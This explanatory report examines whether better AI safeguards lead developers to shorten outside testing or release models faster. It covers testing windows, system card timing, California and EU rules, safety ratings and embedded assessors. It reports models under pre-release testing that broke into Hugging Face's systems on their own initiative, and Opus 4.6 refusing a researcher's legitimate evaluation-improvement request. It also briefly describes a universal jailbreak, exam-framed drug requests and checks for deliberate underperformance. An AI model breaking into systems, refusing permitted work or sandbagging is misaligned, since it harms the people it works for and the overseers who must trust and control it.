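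Most testing happens inside the companies, both during and after training. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI says it ran its full set of safety tests, had specialists look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. A short period of outside testing could be a small part of a long process. It still matters, because it is the only part controlled by people with no stake in the launch.

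### Can automated tests do more in less time?

OpenAI gave automation as the main reason for its shorter tests, and automation does let developers run many more tests. In one audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic launched twenty AI agents at once to look for bad behaviour. A model then read their findings and suggested twenty new lines of inquiry for another twenty agents. Anthropic repeated this cycle about fifty times, for a total of roughly a thousand investigations. People had already noticed that the model reliably refused plain requests for help with making illegal drugs but sometimes complied when the same request looked like an advanced exam question, and the investigations added evidence of this weakness. Human testers would need far longer than three days to try that many approaches.

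Automation can also reduce how much people have to read. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had another model check 1,000 test transcripts for signs that Opus was deliberately underperforming or refusing. Apart from one biology test with many refusals, researchers read only the transcripts that the checker had flagged, and they found that every flag was a mistake.

In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, however, Mowshowitz objects that most of the card consists of Claude evaluating Claude, with little or no human supervision. If the evaluator and the model it tests share a blind spot, running more tests will not reveal it. Anthropic guarded against this to some extent in its comparison with other companies' models, where it had models from three different developers score every transcript.

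A harder problem is that automation saves time on running tests, but Apollo lacked time to design them. AI could help with design too, but in February 2026 it sometimes refused. In one example from the system card, an Anthropic researcher asked Opus 4.6 to write code that would make test prompts look more like real use. The model refused, saying this would undermine safety evaluations, although the purpose was to improve them.

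OpenAI expanded its automated tests when its updates were already becoming more frequent. Nobody has published the figures needed to show that automation then sped up releases further, such as the hours of testing per model before and after a set of tests was automated.

### Whether testing before launch comes too late

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, thinks the period just before launch is the wrong time for outside testing. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Axios quotes him as writing. He argues that a capable, misaligned model will already do damage during training or internal testing, so a test in the last week before launch can't prevent harm done in the previous three months.

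Events in 2026 support him. In July, while OpenAI was safety-testing models it had not yet released publicly, the models acted on their own initiative and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An outside test of Claude Mythos timed to its public launch would have come months after Anthropic's staff began using the model.

Hobbhahn's argument is weaker for misuse. Outsiders who want help with a biological weapon generally can't get it from a model that only the developer's employees can use, so that risk still jumps at public launch. Tests of whether safeguards stop such people also make most sense close to launch, when the safeguards are nearly final. The argument is therefore a good reason to add earlier tests, but a weaker reason to drop the late ones.

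If developers follow his advice, the testing window will become a less useful measure. A company that gave evaluators access throughout training but only three days at the end would look worse in the table than one that gave them two weeks at the end and no earlier access. Evaluators who work inside a company have no such window.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and better monitoring would all help but wouldn't solve the underlying problem of containing something much smarter than its makers. He said testing windows are short because companies give outsiders access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them and can't insist on more time.

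### Did better safeguards shorten the tests?

Neither testers nor developers have attributed shorter tests to better safeguards. The Financial Times' sources blamed competition, the testers who spoke to Axios blamed costs and their dependence on the companies, and OpenAI credited automation. Automated tests help a developer find problems but don't stop users from misusing a model, so they are not safeguards in the sense that matters for offsetting. However, a company that cut testing because it trusted its safeguards might not say so.

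The *Code of Practice for GPAI* offers one legitimate way for earlier safety work to reduce testing. A signatory can skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and must not have weaker safeguards or anything else that would materially raise the risk. This exemption could easily cover a cheaper version of an existing model, but it would be hard to apply to a flagship that sets new records, the kind of release for which short testing windows cause the most concern.

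With Claude Opus 5, Anthropic built on earlier work without dropping the tests. The model had stronger cyber abilities than Opus 4.8 but weaker ones than Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already built. Its safeguards matched those of Claude Fable 5, except that they let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. The system card still reports five cyber evaluations, two of them newly added, as well as the UK institute's tests, even though Anthropic could have argued that little was new.

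Relying on safeguards should mean more testing, because the safeguards need testing too. The more a company's decision that a risk is acceptable depends on a safeguard, the more broadly and deeply the code requires it to test that safeguard, including against people trying to defeat it. Before GPT-4's launch, testers mainly had to find out what the model would do, but when a model has dangerous abilities and relies on classifiers to block them, testers have to examine the classifiers as well.

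The UK institute couldn't properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI described the safeguards as its strongest yet, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute needed only six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the safeguards that works for many different requests. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that its own outside testers confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. OpenAI may have launched without the institute's confirmation because it trusted its safeguards, or because it had a release date to meet.

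## Do safety reports appear with the model or after it?

In the first half of 2025, Google and OpenAI each released a prominent model weeks before its system card, and OpenAI released another without one. For major releases since November 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have generally published the card on launch day.

Publication lag is the number of days from a model's first public availability to the publication of its system card. People can disagree about both dates. OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, starting with businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), so someone could count from that day or from when everyone else got access. An announced launch date can also be slightly later than first use. OpenAI reported results for GPT-5.1 from A/B tests, which compare versions by giving some users the new one,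 so some people had apparently used the model before its launch. The date can also vary by country. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 releases by four companies, notes that developers have sometimes released models later in Europe or not at all.

Some models are never released to the public, so there is no lag between public release and safety report to measure. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic published a 244-page card for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave access only to selected partners. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos since February 24, so the card came out 42 days after internal use began.

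The comparisons below measure the time between when customers or the public can first use a model, including as a preview, and the first document with safety results for that model. That document can be an addendum, which updates an earlier card instead of replacing it. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists many addenda. For example, GPT-6.1 Terra has an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card.

### The disputes of 2025

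Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview in late March 2025 without a system card, and promoted it as its most capable model yet. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that a spokesperson said on April 2 that Google had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming", but it still hadn't appeared a week later. Google had promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports for all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made similar promises under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

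The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card came out about three weeks after the preview and was six pages long. Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its commitments. According to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, the company planned a fuller technical report for the final version and said it would publish such reports "once per model family". The card came out before the final version, but the public was already using the preview, and the longer report didn't appear until late June.

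Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, thought the late, thin card suggested that Google hadn't finished its safety testing. He also raised the possibility that it had finished but had a new policy of withholding results until it released the model to all users. Google's statement on April 2 supports the second explanation, though no outsider confirmed it at the time. Bankston also worried that reporting once per model family might mean Google would stop publishing results for versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the model they are based on.

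That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, to publish reports on a set timeline, and to name its outside testers and say how long they had to test. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that Google said it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had been among the testers of Gemini 2.5. Google had not answered Fortune's questions in April about whether the institute tested the model, and the public waited about five months to find out.

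Early in 2025, OpenAI also released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its system card (TechCrunch, 2025). In April it released GPT-4.1 and said there would be no safety report because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, scored higher than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

That argument fits the wording of the White House promise, which covered only models that beat the state of the art, but it is less convincing as an account of risk. OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose risks it had rated in published tests as below the level at which it would withhold a model. Without new results, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 was still below that level. Anthropic has since taken a different approach, publishing a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 while stating that the model was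 less capable than its larger ones.

### What the law now requires

No law required any of these reports at the time. California and the European Union have since introduced reporting requirements, but they differ in who gets to read the reports.

California's Senate Bill 53 became law on September 29, 2025, and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It requires developers to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers can meet the requirement with a system card that contains this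 information.

California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Giving a model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count. A public preview would count, and on a plain reading so would a limited release to business customers. This definition is broader than the one the British lawmakers had asked for a month earlier. A developer covered by the law could not delay its report for three weeks by calling the model a preview.

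But California's law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) discusses what that means for rules based on computing power, and a reply points out that Anthropic's statement doesn't rule out that the Mythos and Fable models used more. If the disclosure is right, the law's publication duty doesn't apply to most of the year's Claude models, and Anthropic publishes their cards voluntarily. The threshold also changes the argument over models like GPT-4.1, because a developer can avoid the duty if it trained the model with less computing power than the threshold, but not by saying that it has a better model.

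The penalties are small for companies of this size. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls the bill "very light-touch", and legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is 0.2% of a year's sales.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Companies can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Those that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the European market. The report is more detailed than most public cards and must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

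A signatory can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. It must still send an interim report without delay, explaining why the risks are acceptable. The public waited about as long for the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, but here the regulator would have the main argument from the start.

The code requires much less disclosure to the public. Signatories must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the code sets no deadline for it. They don't need to publish one for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. A company could therefore comply with the code and still release its public card late or not at all.

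### Have lags become shorter?

The table compares cases from spring 2025 with major releases since November 2025, using the dates on developers' cards where available.

| Model | First available | Safety report | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | Early 2025 | Weeks later | Weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro preview (Google) | Late March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | By April 9, 2025 | Days at most |
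| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None planned at launch | No report |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 16, 2025 | By April 17, 2025 | 0 or 1 day |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | November 12, 2025 | November 12, 2025 (addendum) | 0 days |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | February 5, 2026 | February 5, 2026 | 0 days |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (OpenAI) | March 5, 2026 | March 5, 2026 | 0 days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 23, 2026 | April 23, 2026 | 0 days |
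| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 9, 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 0 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 3, 2026, businesses first | September 3, 2026 | 0 days |

All six of the later releases had a card on the first day, a clear improvement on Deep Research and GPT-4.1. But OpenAI could already publish promptly when it chose to. It released o3 and o4-mini with a report in the same week that it declined to write one for GPT-4.1. Some of the apparent improvement could also come from how the cases were selected. The earlier ones are in the table because journalists noticed a problem, while the later ones are mostly flagships, which are the most likely to get a card promptly.

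The later rows cover only two developers, so they don't show whether Google has started publishing reports sooner since Gemini 2.5 Pro, or how Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers compare. A developer missing from those rows didn't necessarily publish late.

It is also hard to credit California's law for launch-day reports, because OpenAI published GPT-5.1's addendum on launch day, seven weeks before the law took effect. OpenAI may have been preparing for the law, responding to criticism or following its normal practice for flagship models. The law does make it riskier to go back to late reports, at least for models above the computing threshold.

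Publishing a safety report with the model gives outsiders much more information in the first days after release, as an early dispute under the California law illustrates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) came out with the model on February 5. By February 10, a watchdog group called the Midas Project was accusing OpenAI of breaking the law, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company had not applied the extra safeguards that its Preparedness Framework therefore required. OpenAI replied that these were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the card.

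### Did GPT-5.4 Pro have its own safety tests?

A system card can come out on time without covering every model released that day. On March 5, 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro, but the system card covered only Thinking. Two safety researchers then argued online that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including some biology research, and that OpenAI had released it with no public safety tests. They said the same had happened with GPT-5.2 Pro in December. They found out by accident, after spending $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the Thinking version they meant to use.

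Commenters corrected the researchers on several points. Pro probably used the same underlying model as Thinking rather than a separate one, with extra software that makes several attempts at a problem and picks the best one. OpenAI had explained this for o3-pro in 2025 and referred readers to the o3 card. It had also said in the GPT-5 card that results for the standard version were good proxies for the Pro version. Others had criticised the practice before. The researchers accepted these corrections and edited their post.

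The corrections don't fully answer the complaint, because extra attempts can make a system more capable. OpenAI acknowledged this in the GPT-5 card. The standard version was close to the "High" threshold in biology, so OpenAI ran its biology tests on the Pro version too. It may have done something similar for GPT-5.4 Pro, or decided that it didn't need to, but it hadn't said which. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had already sensibly suggested, when discussing o3-pro, that if the company skips a full assessment because the results would be similar, it should say so. The card for GPT-5.5, seven weeks after GPT-5.4, was clearer. In it, OpenAI said that it tests the Pro version separately when the extra computing could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

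The researchers thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's existing safeguards, such as classifiers for dangerous biology and chemistry, would also apply to it. They worried more about the precedent and about outsiders underestimating what the best systems could do.

California's law probably wouldn't require a separate report in a case like this, because it applies to new or substantially modified models and measures computing used in training, not in answering questions. The European code comes closer to covering it, giving increased computing at the time of use as an example of a change that can require a company to update its Model Report, if the change materially undermines the argument that the risks are acceptable.

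### What a lag can show

A late card shows that the developer didn't make publication a condition of launch, but the developer may still have finished its tests on time. It could have tested thoroughly, written a full internal report and then taken a few weeks to prepare a public version. Choosing between Bankston's two explanations for the Gemini delay would require the dates of the tests, which Google hasn't published.

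Lags matter more when developers release models often. From the start of 2026 to the launch of Fable 5 in June, the median gap between Anthropic's new models was 42 days. At that pace, with a three-week lag, the public would have no card for about half of a model's time as the company's newest. In 2023, when GPT-4 led the field for about a year, the same lag would have covered only about 6% of its time in the lead.

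A safety report released at the same time as a model can still contain results from a different version of it. In December 2024, OpenAI drew criticism for a safety report whose benchmark results came from a different version of the model than the one it had deployed. OpenAI also relied on "near-final checkpoints" to conclude that GPT-5.1 had no plausible chance of reaching the High threshold in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 states that its results come from the final versions unless it specifies otherwise, which makes it easier to tell which model they describe.

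Developers sometimes revise a card after launch, too. The Fable 5 card is more than 300 pages long and was ready on launch day, June 9 (Willison, 2026, gives the same date). Two days later, Anthropic had to rewrite parts of it because the company had changed how one safeguard worked. On June 25, Anthropic corrected the card's summary of alignment risk from "low" to "very low", to match the main text. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added an explanation of which alignment tests it had built after training the model and expanded its warning that finding no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. Readers of only the first version missed information they needed to interpret the results.

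The lag between a model's release and its safety report is weak evidence about whether safeguards speed up releases. A developer can eliminate the lag by holding the launch until the system card is ready, or by making the card quicker to write. Reusing GPT-5's safeguards for GPT-5.1 probably saved OpenAI some writing, but the company hasn't said whether a full card would have delayed the launch.

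## What do outside ratings and assessors show?

In 2026, the large AI developers with the best safety grades also released models most often. Safeguards may have sped up their releases, but other causes could also explain the pattern, and there are too few developers to tell which explanation is right. Outside assessors who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in the second half of 2026 can see far more than the graders. So far, they have not reported that safeguards changed a release date.

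### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), one of the broadest current ratings, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing, and existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The nonprofit publishes the index about twice a year, and this is the fourth edition.

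The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from system cards, research papers, policy documents, benchmark results and news reports. They also surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and David Krueger, a founding research director of the UK AI Security Institute. Each expert graded only areas in their own field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas. On its scale, an A is worth 4 points, a C is worth 2 and an F is worth 0.

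The table covers three of the four editions. The 2024 grades come from an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, which gives exact grades only for Anthropic and Meta.

| Developer | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C | 2.28 |
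| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Some of the latest grade changes are smaller than they look. The institute appears to round scores down to the next letter grade, and a C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI lost its C+ by 0.02 points. xAI missed a D- by 0.05 points.

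The method also changed between the last two editions. The institute added two indicators under current harms, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use of their AI. Either could lower a company's grade even if its safety work stayed the same. A new expert joined the panel, and for the first time xAI did not return the survey, so the panel had less evidence about it. Because the experts choose their own weights, nobody can calculate how much of each change in grade came from the method.

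The companies' conduct also changed. Meta published a more detailed safety framework, which probably helped its grade. But Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the voluntary safety system starting to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement. Dropping a pledge to pause is directly relevant to offsetting, because such a pledge limits how fast a company can go. Anthropic's grade stayed the same and Meta's rose despite these changes.

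Existential safety remains the weakest area. Fortune (2025) reported that companies got only Ds and Fs for it in the Winter 2025 edition. The best grade in the Summer 2026 edition was a D+.

### Other ratings

SaferAI, another nonprofit, ranks companies' published safety frameworks and last updated its ranking in July 2026. It assesses how a company identifies risks, whether it sets measurable thresholds for them, what it does to reduce them and who is responsible. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade safety frameworks, although the institute's own panel does the scoring. Agreement between the two ratings is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate investigations.

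Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index gives companies points for disclosure. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, for instance, a company earns one point if it names its web crawler (the program that collects text from websites) and explains how site owners can opt out. The amount of text the crawler collects doesn't affect this point.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI directly tested the safeguards of four models under the same conditions. It measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get a model to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Such tests can give very different results from company-wide grades. Although the safeguards on OpenAI's model held and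 those on Google's broke, the AI Safety Index gave both companies a C for current harms, the area that is supposed to include resistance to attacks.

A newer tracker compares how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that the models differed widely and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst.

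One widely reported finding from November 2026 is an estimate of Anthropic's pace of development, though it can be mistaken for a safety rating. An Associated Press story, which ran as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), said an "independent monitoring group" had found Anthropic developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. A later AP story, ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), names the group as METR, which gave Anthropic no grade.

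### Do better-rated developers release faster?

If offsetting is common, developers that improve their safeguards should then release models faster or test them less. The simplest check is to compare grades with release counts. SwiftAlerts counted major releases for five of the companies in the index:

| Developer | Index score, Summer 2026 | Major releases, four quarters to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
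| Anthropic | 2.66 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 5 |
| Google | 2.01 | 4 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 2 |

The two orderings are almost identical. Counting Meta's Muse Spark, which SwiftAlerts left out, would give Meta one release and leave the order unchanged.

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match, from −1 if one is the reverse of the other to 1 if they are the same. Here it is 0.9. Five companies can be ordered in 120 ways. Five of those orderings match the grades at least this well, and another five are at least this close to the reverse order. Chance alone would therefore produce a correlation this strong, in either direction, about 8% of the time, which falls short of the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Even with seven companies, the correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to meet that standard.

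The result also depends on how releases are counted. Under Keenable's looser rule, OpenAI has more than twice as many releases as Anthropic. Swapping those two in the table lowers the correlation to 0.8, and a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

A snapshot like this isn't a direct test of the prediction anyway, because offsetting is about what a developer does after its safeguards improve. The changes over time are mixed:

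- Anthropic's grade stayed at C+ between the last two editions, while the gaps between its flagship releases kept shrinking.
- OpenAI's grade slipped slightly, but its gaps shrank too.
- Meta was the only company whose grade rose. After a year without a frontier model, it launched Muse Spark and, by late July, Muse Spark 1.1.
- xAI fell to an F and still launched Grok 4.5 by late July.

Meta's case fits offsetting, but the launch of Muse Spark may itself have helped raise the grade, because a launch gives the panel new safety documents to read. Governments also affect release dates. US restrictions on GPT-5.6 delayed its public launch until July 9, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*.

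FAR.AI's results give a slightly better comparison because they measure safeguards instead of paperwork. The two developers whose safeguards held, Anthropic and OpenAI, also have the clearest evidence of faster releases since 2024, as offsetting predicts. But there were only four developers, so a random choice of two would produce that pair one time in six. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have had more people and money for both safeguards and launches.

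Checking whether better-rated developers test less is even harder, because almost all the published testing windows come from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI came first for risk assessment in the Summer 2026 index, partly because it works with a wide range of outside testers. That July, testers told Axios they were getting far less time than before. A developer can score well for having many outside testers while giving each only a few days.

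### What the grades reward

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index depends mainly on what companies choose to publish. The institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them. It can't check most companies' claims, so it has to assume that official reports are true. In the institute's 2025 survey, for example, OpenAI described the access it had given outside testers to early and final versions of o3.

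Disclosure can change a company's overall score considerably. Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing and xAI got a D. If Anthropic had kept all its safety practices but received xAI's grade in this area, its overall score would have fallen by about 0.4 points, to roughly the same as OpenAI's. Disclosing less would probably have lowered the score further, because the panel would also have had less evidence in the other five areas.

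A candid company could therefore take on more risk and still keep a good grade, for example by publishing an excellent system card for every model while doubling the number of models it releases. None of these ratings measures the risk that remains once both safeguards and release decisions are taken into account. FAR.AI comes closest for safeguards, but it tests one model at a time, so its results would not change if a developer released twice as many models or gave its staff access months earlier.

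### Assessors inside the companies

Outside evaluators had some access to unreleased models before autumn 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The push to give evaluators a more permanent presence at AI companies grew after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company monitors every use of it, and outsiders can't judge these procedures by testing the model alone.

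METR staff began an assessment at Anthropic on August 12. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". The company gave six METR employees equipment and workspace in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require redactions. Anthropic did have a veto over a lighter review that METR had begun under earlier terms. It didn't use the veto or redact anything, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

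In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR and Apollo as assessors, along with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up the company's research, and its risk reports | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
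| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo needs confirmation or its own proof before publishing what staff tell it |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | The first phase covers a single training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
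| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and fix training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research has six people working on its embedded evaluation pilot with OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly is essential to the deal. For example, Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something an employee said.

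Transluce has a similar right to report which requests for access OpenAI turned down. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the project will run for six weeks from early December and that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce but does cover the computing costs. Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use. It can't publish those results, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings. Transluce could therefore see evidence of offsetting through riskier internal use and be unable to tell the public.

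In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said that the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the terms break Altman's promise but welcomes the choice of assessors. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

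### What the assessors have found

Bot Mutiny reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers.

The most useful finding for judging public ratings is that a rater working from public documents would have seen a more reassuring version of Anthropic's Risk Report for August 2026 than the private one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and called a figure above two plausible.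 METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

The factor of two matters because it is part of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the project, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), giving her personal view that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

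Lorica reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration in progress to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. These estimates are about how quickly models improve, so they don't directly explain release dates. But they mean that much of Anthropic's recent speed-up may have little to do with safeguards.

An earlier review, METR (2026), comes closest to judging a release. In May 2026, three months after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6, METR assessed the company's argument that the model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but largely because of evidence that had appeared since the launch, including its own tests. It found that Anthropic's evidence didn't support the conclusion. The problems included a staff survey with too few people, in which Anthropic had counted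 a missing answer as a "no". This suggests that Anthropic was more confident than its published evidence justified, but not that its safeguards caused that confidence or led it to launch earlier.

OpenAI has written that outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions. But none of the announced assignments for its new assessors covers how the company sets launch dates or decides how long to test, although inside access could in principle include planned release dates.

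## Have safeguards let developers release models they would otherwise have held back?

Anthropic says safeguards have let it do this in at least one case. It kept its Mythos-class models from the public for about four months in 2026, and said it could release one in June because its safeguards had become good enough. It is harder to say whether the release offset the safety gained from those safeguards, because that depends on how much harm followed.

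### How Claude Fable 5 reached the public

Anthropic had a Mythos-class model by February 2026. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software through Project Glasswing. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that criminals could have done serious damage with it. Anthropic said it hoped to offer the same abilities to everyone once it had safeguards that reliably prevented misuse. On June 9 it announced that the safeguards were "robust enough for a general release" and launched two versions of the same model. It released Claude Fable 5, which had the new safeguards, to everyone and gave the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which had some of them lifted.

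The most important safeguards are classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user is notified. Most people still get a decent answer, so Anthropic can redirect far more requests than it could reasonably refuse.

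A developer can set a classifier to flag only requests that look clearly dangerous, or to flag anything that might be. The narrow setting frustrates fewer users but misses more dangerous requests. Telling dangerous requests from harmless ones more accurately requires a better classifier, which takes time to build. To release the model "both safely and quickly" without waiting for one, Anthropic set its classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless, and it redirected most requests about biology and chemistry, whatever their purpose. It planned to narrow the blocking after launch.

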